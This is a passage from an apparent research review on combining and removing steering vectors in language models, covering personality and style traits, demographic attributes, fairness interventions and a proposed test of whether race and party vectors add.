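The clearest case of vectors adding up comes from *PERSONA*, by Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026). They used the Big Five, a standard model of personality with five dimensions, and made a vector for each end of each dimension, such as "outgoing" and "solitary". For each vector, they prompted Qwen2.5-7B to show a trait in some answers and suppress it in others, then took the difference between the average activations of the two sets. They injected the vectors at layer 20, and GPT-4.1-mini scored how strongly the answers expressed each trait, from 0 to 100. On a sample of 200 answers, GPT-4.1-mini's scores had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of three human experts.

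One test added the vectors for "inventive" and "nervous", which hardly overlap, and also scored carelessness, which neither vector was meant to change. The last row of the table shows the unsteered scores plus the separate effects of the two vectors.

| Vectors added, at strength 1 | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
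| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| Prediction from addition | 88.2 | 45.4 | 11.2 |

Both target traits come within a point of the prediction, so neither vector loses much of its effect when the other is present. Feng and colleagues emphasize the exact match for carelessness more, but it is the weaker result. The inventive vector adds only 0.7 points to the carelessness prediction, raising it from 10.5 to 11.2, and the confidence intervals for trait scores in another of their experiments were about ±1 point or wider. The match therefore mainly shows that the nervous vector's side effect persisted when the vectors were added.

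That side effect is small given that the nervous and careless vectors have a cosine of 0.60. The nervous vector raises the carelessness score by only 7.7 points, while the careless vector raises it by 81. A large cosine therefore need not produce a large side effect. However, the unsteered score of 2.8 is close to the bottom of the scale, where a real shift in the activation might barely change the score.

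In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues kept the outgoing vector at strength 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. At layer 20, the agreeableness score rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while the extraversion score rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. The effects are not fully independent, since extraversion increased slightly with the compassionate vector at all five layers they tried, but per unit of strength it changed about a ninth as much as agreeableness.

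Only some pairs of Feng and colleagues' vectors are approximately orthogonal, although the researchers describe the whole set that way. The cosine is 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable", 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless", and −0.71 between "calm" and "careless". The researchers attribute these overlaps to stereotypes in the training text, where calm people are often reliable too. Adding the calm and dependable vectors would be a harder test than adding two that barely overlap, and a closer parallel to correlated attributes such as race and party. But "dependable" would be a poor trait to test with, because the unsteered model already scores 93.5 on it.

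### A language and a length

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier attempts to add steering vectors had failed because researchers chose the wrong layers and strengths. One combination they tested was meant to make models answer English questions briefly and in another language. They used two Llama and two Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They computed each language vector by subtracting the average activation for English sentences from the average for sentences in one of nine other languages. They derived the conciseness vector from 540 prompts with and without a request such as "Be concise".

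The researchers scaled all vectors to length one and tested each alone at four layers and five strengths. The language vector worked best in early layers and the conciseness vector nearer the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they injected the language vector at layer 6 with strength 4 and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with strength 6. They scored the pair by the harmonic mean of three measures: the share of answers in the target language, the reduction in length, and the relevance of the answers. A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is low, so a short answer in English could not score well.

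Adding the two vectors was a modest success. It produced short answers in the target language, although one German example that the researchers list as successful is barely grammatical. For all four models, the pair generally scored below plain instructions to answer briefly in that language, and the results varied widely between languages. The lower scores don't by themselves show that addition failed, because a single vector can also be weaker than an instruction.

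Kang and colleagues think vectors may need to be nearly perpendicular to combine well, and they point to a slight overlap between the language and conciseness vectors in late layers. That explanation doesn't fit this experiment well, because they injected both vectors in the first half of the network, where they found no consistent overlap. They also injected them at different layers, so the two were never added together at a single point.

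### Four ways to combine writing preferences

Less favourable evidence comes from older work by Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), who tried to steer several behaviours with one summed vector and found this "largely unsuccessful", according to Ghasemi and colleagues. Kang and colleagues say that those vectors represented abstract concepts related to safety and interfered with one another.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, ran a larger test with 36 writing preferences, including rhyme, emojis, sarcasm and a formal tone. They first tuned each vector alone, at layer 16 or 20, to express the preference as strongly as possible while the text remained coherent. They then combined vectors in four ways:

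1. **Orthogonalising** trims from v₂ the part that lies along v₁ before adding the two. For opposed vectors, this weakens the attribute with the trimmed vector. In the example of the concise and expert tones, the activation moves by 1 along the untrimmed vector but by only 0.35 along the original version of the trimmed one, compared with 0.55 under plain addition.
2. **Using different layers** means injecting each vector at the layer where it works best alone. Both vectors keep their full strength, but the later one meets activations that the earlier one has already changed.
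3. **Averaging the tuned vectors** halves the push from each. With four vectors, each gets a quarter of its tuned strength.
4. **Averaging vectors of length one** also removes differences in length. The researcher has to choose a common strength and may have to change it whenever the number of vectors changes.

The table gives the average expression of the two preferences and the coherence of the text. GPT-4.1-mini scored both from 0 to 100. When the same vectors were applied one at a time, expression averaged about 76 in Qwen2.5-7B and 72 in Llama 3.1-8B.

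| Method | Qwen, expression | Qwen, coherence | Llama, expression | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalising | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Averaging tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Averaging at length one, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Averaging at length one, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Every method loses at least 15 points of expression, and only averaging at length one meets the researchers' coherence threshold of 75. The first three methods are hard to rank because they differ only when both preferences work best at the same layer. Otherwise, Subbiah and colleagues inject each vector at its own layer under all three methods.

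Differences in steering strength probably explain much of why these results seem to contradict those of Feng and colleagues, who also used Qwen2.5-7B, the same recipe for extracting vectors, and the same judge. Feng and colleagues added their vectors at strength 1. Subbiah and colleagues tuned theirs between about 0.5 and 5.5 to get the strongest expression that left the text coherent. If one vector already brings the model close to incoherence, adding another at full strength is likely to make the text incoherent, even if the two would add well at lower strengths.

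Scaling the vectors to length one and then averaging them avoids this by applying a weaker push. Subbiah and colleagues set the common strength to twice the average length of the vectors at that layer, so each of two vectors pushes as much as a vector of average length would at strength 1. Part of the lost expression must come from this weaker push rather than from interference between the vectors. Separating the two effects would require comparing the pair with each vector alone at the same reduced strength.

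One preference often dominated the output, and more so when the vectors were scaled to the same length of one. A researcher who sees only one of two attributes in the output therefore can't conclude that its vector was longer.

Performance fell further with more vectors. Subbiah and colleagues steered emails and summaries toward up to four preferences at once, such as a step-by-step structure, similes, ampersands and the style of a children's book. With four, most methods produced text that expressed the preferences weakly or not at all. The change of task partly explains the low scores, since many vectors were less effective in emails and summaries than in the short questions used to extract them. For methods that average the vectors, some of the decline also occurs because each added vector reduces the contribution of the others.

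### Retraining each probe on steered activations

When researchers inject vectors one after another, they estimate v₂ from ordinary activations but add it at a layer where the push along v₁ has already changed the activations. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this mismatch in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*. They trained a probe for one Big Five trait on ordinary activations and used its weights as the steering vector. They then steered the model along this vector at random strengths and trained the next probe on a mixture of steered and unsteered activations. They trained each later probe on activations that included pushes from all the earlier vectors.

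The random pushes are unrelated to the trait the new probe has to detect, so they act as noise along v₁, and training reduces the probe's weight there. For example, suppose the two traits' directions have a cosine of 0.46 and activations have a variance of 1 in every direction. If the random pushes add a variance of 9 along v₁, the total there becomes 10. The best linear probe divides each component by its variance, so its component along v₁ falls from 0.46 to 0.046. The probe's cosine with v₁ is then about 0.05, which makes them nearly orthogonal.

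Hoppe and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B by trying to raise extraversion and neuroticism while lowering agreeableness. GPT-4 scored the model's answers to a personality questionnaire from 1 to 5. The table also gives perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable and rises sharply when a model produces nonsense.

| Version | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
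|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Separately trained probes | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Retrained probes | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Retrained probes, random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

With retrained probes, all three traits moved substantially in the intended directions. Retraining was not enough by itself, because the same procedure barely changed the traits when applied at random layers. The full method also increased perplexity by 46%. The scores are evidence that the method can control the traits, but not that the vectors' effects add, because they don't show whether each trait moved as far as it would have alone.

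The method needs about 10,000 labelled texts per trait and a fixed order of training. Each new probe must account for the earlier vectors, so a trait's direction depends on which traits were trained before it. Hoppe and colleagues find that the safe steering strength for each trait falls as more traits are active.

### Rotating instead of adding

Ghasemi and colleagues propose to stop adding vectors altogether. They build on an earlier method for a single attribute, which turns the activation within a plane instead of lengthening it. Separate rotations for several attributes would bring back the old problem, because the planes overlap and one rotation can undo another. Their method, ORBIT, therefore makes one rotation in a space that contains all the planes. It works as follows:

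1. For each attribute, the researcher takes the difference of means and the main direction of the remaining variation. These two directions define a plane.
2. A standard matrix calculation merges the planes into one joint space, with at most two dimensions per attribute.
3. As the model generates each token, the method reads the activation's position along each attribute's difference of means. A positive reading means that the attribute is already present and needs no correction. A negative reading becomes a weight, which is larger the further the activation lies on the wrong side.
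4. The weighted sum of the attributes' directions gives a target direction.
5. The method splits the activation into a part inside the joint space and a part outside it. It turns the inside part towards the target without changing its length, and leaves the outside part alone.

Suppose the two attributes' directions are perpendicular and the part of the activation inside their joint space is (−3, −4). The weights are 3 and 4, so the target direction is (0.6, 0.8). Rotating the inside part to that direction gives (3, 4), which still has length 5. Because a rotation only redirects what is already in the joint space, its effect can be weak, so Ghasemi and colleagues usually also add a small vector along each attribute's direction.

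They compared ORBIT with plain addition on five tones, such as "cautious" and "casual", and five traits, including empathy and deception. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 10 on every target attribute. The table shows the average increase in score over unsteered Llama-3.2-3B.

| Attributes steered at once | Tones, addition | Tones, ORBIT | Traits, addition | Traits, ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
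| 1 | 1.95 | 2.31 | 1.26 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 1.83 |

The gain from adding steering vectors shrinks quickly as the number of attributes grows. ORBIT keeps most of its gain for traits, but loses more than half of it for tones when there are just two. With three tones, addition scored slightly higher on average than ORBIT in the other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each attribute appears equally often in every row, but comparisons between rows are still rough because the unsteered scores also rise with the number of attributes.

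Ghasemi and colleagues also measured the share of target attributes that improved in each answer. For pairs of traits in Llama-3.2-3B, their text gives 57% for ORBIT and 32% for addition, while their table gives 81% and 42%. ORBIT is ahead in both, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

The comparison does not isolate the benefit of rotation. ORBIT intervenes twice in every layer, whereas researchers usually add vectors at only a few layers because each addition tends to make the activation longer. Ghasemi and colleagues think ORBIT's sustained intervention is why it can steer traits that resist addition. The method adds little computation, but it replaces whatever the activation contained inside the joint space, such as a fine gradation between two tones, with the target direction.

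### Steering with sparse features

Another possible fix is to start with vectors that have less in common. These could come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. If "concise" and "expert" used different features, a researcher could add those features and leave out whatever the two tones share. But training the autoencoder takes a lot of compute, and someone has to decide which features belong to an attribute.

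There is little evidence so far that sparse steering would work better. Ghasemi and colleagues report that on an earlier benchmark, AxBench, simple linear methods can match or outperform sparse autoencoders at steering single attributes. Feng and colleagues compared their vectors with a method that changes selected neurons, the individual units of a network. The vectors scored higher on average (9.60 out of 10 against 9.43), mainly because of openness (9.81 against 8.50), but the neuron method did better on extraversion and neuroticism. Feng and colleagues suggest that a small set of neurons captures only some facets of a broad trait such as openness. Neither comparison combined attributes, so we can't tell from them whether sparse steering reduces interference.

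Race may be an especially difficult case because *Tracing the Latent Threads* found it spread over many features. A vector built from only a few of them would be cleaner but could leave out much of what the model associates with a racial group.

### From writing styles to demographic attributes

The results for traits and styles show that two steering vectors added together can each keep nearly their full effect, at least for one pair with little overlap at moderate strength. They also show that the outcome depends on the vectors' lengths, the angle between them, the layer and the strength. If a researcher adds a race vector and a party vector and sees only the effect of party in the answers, a poor choice of any of these may be the cause, so the result would not show that the model combines race and party by dominance.

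The standard for successfully combining traits is harder to apply to demographic personas. Someone who asks for a concise expert wants to notice both qualities, so the combination fails if one vector hides or cancels the other. A demographic persona is meant to match the answers of a group. Suppose Black respondents say yes to some question more often than average and Republicans less often. Addition predicts that the two shifts partly cancel for Black Republicans, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that the answers of real groups are close to additive. In this case, cancellation would be the right result, and a method that made both attributes conspicuous would produce a caricature.

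The claim that v_AB = v_A + v_B also depends on the vectors' lengths. If stating a party moves the activation by 10 and stating a race moves it by 3, the two vectors have lengths 10 and 3. Scaling both to length one before adding them tests a different claim, in which party and race move the activation by the same amount.

Methods that remove the overlap between steering vectors have a similar drawback. The overlap between race and party may reflect an association that the model has learned, whereas overlap between two writing styles may just be a nuisance. Orthogonalising the vectors or retraining a probe on steered activations can remove such an association from the vectors, so better control over the output would not show that the model represents race and party separately.

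The experiments with traits also test far fewer combinations than a demographic study would need, since a sum that works for Black Republicans may fail for Asian Republicans. Rennard and Xypolopoulos's survey data cover hundreds of such pairs, whereas the prediction for inventiveness, nervousness and carelessness concerns a single pair. Each Big Five dimension has two ends, and subtracting a vector generally moves the model towards the opposite end. But subtracting a vector for "Black" does not specify whether the result should be White, Asian or Hispanic.

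A single score can summarise how nervous an answer sounds, but not how well a model represents a Republican, because party is related to opinions on taxes, religion, policing and many other subjects by different amounts and in different directions. A vector could make every answer sound more Republican to a judge and still move half of these opinions too far. Testing a sum of demographic vectors therefore requires many questions for which real people's answers are known. It also requires testing each vector alone at the same layer and strength.

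## Whether adding or removing demographic vectors reproduces intersectional behaviour

Suppose a researcher adds vectors for "Black" and "Republican" to a model's activations. The researcher can compare the result with the activation the model computes when a prompt describes a Black Republican, the answers the model gives to that prompt, or the answers of real Black Republicans. The result can be close to one of these but not the others, so whether the vector sum "reproduces" an intersectional persona depends on which comparison is used.

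### Three targets

The first two targets are linked. If steering made the activations at one layer identical to those under the joint prompt at every token, the answers would also be identical, because the later layers receive no other input. A near match could still produce different answers, since the small remaining difference may lie along a direction to which the readout is very sensitive. The answers can also match when the activations don't, because many different activations lead to the same answer.

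The second and third targets differ whenever the model portrays a group wrongly. Suppose 50% of people say yes to a question, and attribute A shifts that figure by +10 points and attribute B by −5. The model gets each attribute right on its own but keeps only A when the prompt states both, so it answers 60%. Among real people with both attributes, 55% say yes, because the attributes' effects nearly add in real groups. Steering that expressed both attributes at full strength would also give 55%, matching real people but missing the model's answer to the joint prompt by 5 points. That would be a failure for a study of how the model handles prompts, but an improvement for a synthetic survey.

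No published experiment appears to have added two demographic steering vectors and compared the result with a prompt naming both attributes or with the matching human subgroup. Cyberey and colleagues injected gender and race vectors one at a time. Rennard and Xypolopoulos studied only models' answers and describe testing the model's internal representations as the natural next step. The experiments that did add vectors together used personality traits and writing styles. The closest evidence on demographics comes from removing vectors rather than adding them.

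### Removing one cue of two

Yan and colleagues removed the direction for one cue from conversations that contained two. They averaged the activation contrasts for each attribute over their scenarios, subtracted the part that lay along the other attribute's average, and scaled the result to length one. During generation they then applied

h′ = h − α (h · v̂) v̂

at two to six layers. At α = 1 this is ordinary ablation. The researchers tried values from 0.5 to 5 in three models, with three pairs of attributes and either attribute as the target, which gives 18 settings. They report each setting at the strength that reduced the targeted content most. The table lists the seven settings with a significant reduction, in percentage points of recommended films.

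| Model | Cues present | Direction removed | Strength α | Change in films tagged for that cue | Change in films tagged for the other cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Race, gender | Race | 2 | −3.0 | +0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Race, gender | Gender | 5 | −16.9 | +0.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Gender, age | Gender | 5 | −3.9 | −0.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Gender, age | Age | 5 | −2.4 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Race, gender | Race | 5 | −9.2 | not reported |
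| Qwen3-8B | Race, age | Race | 4 | −13.0 | −10.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gender, age | Gender | 5 | −3.0 | −12.8 |

The first three rows are the selective cases, in which the other cue keeps its influence. The clearest is Mistral with race and gender cues, where films tagged for gender became much rarer and those tagged for race hardly changed. Llama's reduction of 3 points (p = 0.02) could easily be chance, because it comes from the best of several strengths in one of 18 settings. In Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction suppressed age content almost as much as race content, and removing the gender direction reduced age content four times as much as gender content.

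Most of these strengths go well beyond removing the component along v̂. At α = 5 the component changes sign and becomes four times as large, which is closer to steering hard away from an attribute than to deleting it. The formula also acts on the whole component, including the part that a neutral conversation would have. If a neutral conversation has a component of 10 and a cued one has 11, α = 1 brings both to 0, and α = 5 moves them to −40 and −44.

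At α = 1, the targeted content fell significantly in only three of the 18 settings, none of them among the three selective cases. In the clear Mistral case, the reduction shrank from 16.9 points to 0.9. The best evidence for exact removal comes from Qwen3-8B with race and age cues, where films tagged for race fell by about 6 points. A random direction that changed each token's activation by the same amount raised them by 0.9. Deleting a direction can therefore reduce an attribute's influence, but the evidence that it can do so selectively comes from strengths that also change much else. At α = 5, only 39–59% of the recommended films overlapped with those of the unaltered model, compared with 76–89% at α = 1.

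Separate control failed in Qwen3-8B even though Yan and colleagues had made each direction perpendicular to the other attribute's average. They attribute the failures to overlap between the attributes' directions, which they infer from the imperfect fit of their mixed contrasts. That inference doesn't follow, because the fit measures how well two vectors together reproduce a third, whatever the angle between the two. A more likely explanation is that an average direction misses most of what is particular to a conversation, so a race direction can be perpendicular to the average age vector and still overlap with the age cues in a given dialogue. Another possibility, which the researchers also raise, is that Qwen3-8B has a common direction for tailoring its answer to the user's identity.

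The result also depends on the data used to build the direction. In Qwen3-8B with race and age cues, removing the age direction built from cues did not reduce age content, but removing one built from conversations that stated the user's age reduced it by 15.5 points at α = 5. In four of the Llama settings where removal had no effect, telling the model to ignore demographics lowered the share of tagged films by 5 to 8 points.

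### Neutralising race and gender together

Karvonen and Marks (2025) had earlier intervened on two demographic directions at once in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked models to decide whether to interview job applicants whose names suggested their race and gender. The models showed little bias when prompts were short and told them not to discriminate. When the prompts also included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

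The researchers then neutralised both directions in four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. For each attribute they took the difference of means on an unrelated set of synthetic decisions, divided each number by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length one. Call the two directions u_race and u_gender. The target on each direction, b, is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. At every token in every layer, the activation becomes

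h′ = h − (h · u_race − b_race) u_race − (h · u_gender − b_gender) u_gender

Moving both groups to the midpoint avoids the difficulty with neutral text in Yan and colleagues' formula. If male and female applicants have average positions of 10 and 12, the method moves both to 11 instead of 0. In early trials, setting the component to zero severely damaged the two Gemma-3 models. With the midpoint, the remaining differences in interview rates were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

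Without the intervention, the models preferred applicants in the alumni networks of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those in the networks of Georgetown or Emory. Neutralising the directions learned from the synthetic decisions also removed most of this preference, even though those decisions did not include this cue.

If the gender and race directions overlap, the formula doesn't quite reach both midpoints. Subtracting the gender part also moves the activation along the race direction, so it ends up offset from the race midpoint by −c times the applicant's original distance from the gender midpoint, where c is the cosine between the two directions. With c = 0.2 and a distance of 5, the race reading is off by 1, and the error depends on the applicant's gender. Repeating the operation in later layers shrinks this error, which may be one reason the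 method works well.

A model can treat races equally and genders equally on average but still treat combinations of the two differently. Suppose it interviewed 60% of Black women, 50% of Black men, 50% of White women and 60% of White men. With equal numbers in each group, the rate would be 55% for Black applicants, White applicants, women and men alike. Yet women would have a 10-point advantage among Black applicants and men a 10-point advantage among White applicants, an interaction of 20 points. Karvonen and Marks report the race and gender gaps separately and leave intersectional bias to future work. Their experiment shows that researchers can neutralise two demographic directions in one model without destroying its abilities, but not what bias remains for particular combinations or what adding the same directions would do.

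### Averaging vectors against prejudice

Combining bias vectors in an ensemble is less like adding demographic vectors than it sounds. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) built nine vectors, for age, race, gender, religion and five other kinds of bias. They contrasted prompts such as "You are very accepting" and "You are very prejudiced", followed by a question or writing task, and tuned each vector over 50 trials. The ensemble is the average of the nine vectors.

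The ensemble, an average of nine steering vectors, was tested on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers. In one question, police stop a speeding car carrying David Li and Timothy Schneider, and the model must say who was driving. Llama 3.1-8B named David Li, but with a steering vector it correctly answered that there was no way to tell. Across all questions, the ensemble raised accuracy from 53.6% to 69.3% in Mistral-7B, from 75.9% to 81.6% in Llama and from 84.7% to 86.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. More surprisingly, in 19 of 27 comparisons it beat the vector tuned for the kind of bias being tested. On questions about race, for example, Mistral scored 66.2% with the race vector and 71.7% with the ensemble.

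Averaging nine perpendicular vectors of equal length would leave each with a ninth of its strength along its own direction, whereas a cosine of 0.5 between every pair would leave five-ninths. The ensemble probably works because its vectors are similar, as the bias vectors of Lu and Rimsky were. The ensemble's vectors all run from prejudice to acceptance, and averaging cancels their differences. This explanation is incomplete, since pooling all the examples to build a single vector lowered Mistral's accuracy to 40.5%.

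Siddique and colleagues kept two intersectional categories of BBQ out of the tuning to test whether the method transfers. Success would be evidence for a general direction against prejudice, but it would not show whether a race vector and a gender vector can be combined by addition. Representing a persona who is Black and Republican requires two vectors that keep their separate content, whereas the ensemble works better when that content is lost.

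### Why removal does not establish addition

Even perfectly selective removal would leave the question of addition open. Write the activation under the joint prompt as

h_AB = h₀ + v_A + v_B + v_I

where h₀ is the activation for neutral text and v_I is the interaction vector, defined as v_AB − v_A − v_B. Removing exactly v_A from this leaves h₀ + v_B + v_I. The interaction is still there, because the model computed it when it read both attributes. Addition starts from h₀ and produces h₀ + v_A + v_B, which lacks the interaction. The two experiments therefore examine different activations, and they are equivalent only if v_I is zero or has no effect on the answer.

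Selective removal is also compatible with dominance. For example, race cues might raise the share of race-tagged films by 20 points on their own but by only 5 points when gender cues are present, because attention carries less information about race to the last token. Removing the gender direction at a later layer would not restore that information. The share of race-tagged films would stay 5 points above neutral, and the researcher would correctly report that removing gender did not change the effect of race in the joint conversation. Testing for addition requires comparing that 5-point effect with the 20-point effect of race cues alone.

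Adding a demographic vector also requires more choices than removing one. Researchers have to choose a specific value, such as Black rather than just "some race", and how strongly to add it. Removal needs no replacement value and has a natural stopping point, such as the average activation for neutral text. Removing a direction may therefore be enough to show that a model depends on race, even if the same direction is too crude to create a persona when added.

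### A direct test

The missing experiment would be feasible with an open model and survey questions for which the answers of real subgroups are available. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Draw the prompts at random.** Each prompt describes a survey respondent, with race and party drawn independently and "not stated" as a possible value of both. A neutral detail replaces each unstated attribute, so that all descriptions have similar lengths. The wording and the order of the attributes also vary at random.
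2. **Extract the vectors.** The researcher averages the activations for prompts with neither attribute, with A alone, with B alone and with both. Subtracting the first average from the others gives v_A, v_B and v_AB. Half of the wordings serve for extraction and the other half for testing.
3. **Fix the strengths.** The researcher injects a·v_A into neutral prompts and picks the strength a at which the answers come closest to those for prompts that state A alone, then does the same for B. Only half of the questions are available for this step.
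4. **Inject the vectors singly and together.** The layer, the tokens and the strengths stay the same, and the questions are new.
5. **Add the interaction vector.** The researcher repeats the joint injection with v_I included.
6. **Compare.** The researcher measures the distance from the steered model to all three targets and runs the same comparison with control vectors.

The persona set of *LLM GerryMandering* is a good template for the first step because it draws six attributes almost independently and places the personas in 50 everyday scenes. However, it lacks the single-attribute prompts that the test needs to detect dominance.

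Step 3 makes sure that an attribute isn't missing from the combined result only because its vector was too weak. Cyberey and colleagues scale their vectors so that strengths from −1 to 1 span the model's own range of associations with the attribute. This is a sensible range to search, but it may not contain a strength that matches the effect of stating the attribute in a prompt. In their judicial task, the race vector raised conviction rates while a stated race lowered them, and no positive strength could have made the two agree. When this happens, the researcher should not go on to test the pair of attributes.

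Adding the interaction vector checks the method. Suppose that v_A = (4, 0), v_B = (0, 3) and v_AB = (3, 1). Then v_I = (−1, −2). Injecting v_A + v_B at strength 1 moves the neutral activation by (4, 3), and including v_I moves it by (3, 1), which equals the average effect of the joint prompt. If the model still doesn't answer as it does under the joint prompt, the injection is at fault, for example because later layers also use information about the persona from tokens that the researcher did not steer. In that case, a failure of the plain sum isn't evidence about whether the attributes combine by addition. Strengths from step 3 that are far from 1 also suggest that the vectors do not carry the attributes' whole effect, so the researcher should run the test at strength 1 as well.

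Random vectors of the same length are the minimum control, but a weak one, because most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions hardly affect the answer. Vectors for two other attributes, such as education and religion, would be a stronger control. If they bring the model's answers as close to those of Black Republicans as the race and party vectors do, the steering has only made the model answer like some persona.

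Similarity scores need a baseline for the same reason. In GPT-4o-mini's survey answers, the error for a pair of attributes had a median cosine of 0.94 with the sum of the two single errors, but the error for an unrelated attribute reached 0.84. The noise floor for the joint prompt is the difference between its answers under two sets of wordings, and steering cannot be expected to match the joint prompt more closely than that. For the human target, the noise floor is the difference between random halves of the same group.

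The answers should be probabilities rather than whole-number ratings. When *LLM GerryMandering* tested alternatives to the additive method on rounded answers with no planted interaction, each one falsely detected an interaction in at least 73% of datasets.

### Reading the results

The table uses the earlier example, in which A alone gives 60%, B alone 45%, the joint prompt 60% and real people 55%. These figures are invented, and a real test would need to show the same pattern across many questions and pairs of attributes.

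| Answer with v_A + v_B | Answer with v_I added | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | The injected effects add. The model's dominance by A comes from an interaction that arises before the steered layer. |
| 60% | 60% | The later layers ignore B even when both vectors have their full strength. |
| 55% | 55% | The injected effects add, but the injection does not reproduce the joint prompt, so the cause of the dominance is still unknown. |
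| 70% | 60% | The plain sum overshoots, and the interaction vector corrects it. |
| 52%, and the same with control vectors | 52% | The effect is not specific to these attributes. |

The first two rows would help distinguish explanations for the gap between activations and answers. Competition for attention predicts the first row's result if the researcher steers after the layers where the competition occurs, because the vectors then bypass it. A readout that stops responding to B when A is present predicts the second. Repeating the test at several layers would narrow down where B loses its influence. If the sum gives 55% at layer 20 and 60% at layer 10, the loss occurs between those layers.

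In the first and third rows, the steered model matches real people better than the model given the joint prompt does. This would be a practical success for synthetic surveys, but it would also mean that the vector sum had failed to reproduce the model's behaviour under the joint prompt.

### Adding inaccurate effects

Steering matches real people in this example because we assumed that the model is right about each attribute alone. Suppose it exaggerates A and answers 75% where real members of group A are at 60%. If the effects of the vectors add perfectly, steering gives 75 − 5 = 70%, which is 15 points above the real figure of 55%. A model that ignored A would answer 45% and be only 10 points off. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of addition, because a model in which one attribute dominates can be closer to real people than one that adds the effects exactly. As with GPT-4o-mini's survey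 answers, adding inaccurate single-attribute effects gives an accurate result only if the errors cancel.

A researcher interested in the human target could set each vector's strength to match the real group's answers instead of the model's. In the example, a weaker v_A that gives 60% alone would bring the sum to 55%. But each vector has the same strength on every question. GPT-4o-mini shifted high earners' answers about paying bills 2.5 times too far. If an open model made the same error, a strength of about 0.4 would correct it, but would also weaken the vector on questions where the model's shift was already too small.

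Choosing a separate strength for each question would solve this only by feeding the survey results into the model. The model should then be compared with much simpler methods. When the answers of Black respondents and of Republicans are available, adding the two groups' shifts predicts the answers of Black Republicans well without a language model. Rennard and Xypolopoulos recommend comparing synthetic respondents with multilevel regression and post-stratification, a standard statistical method that estimates the opinions of small groups from the whole survey. A steered model would be useful for such groups if it outperformed this method on questions not used to set its strengths.
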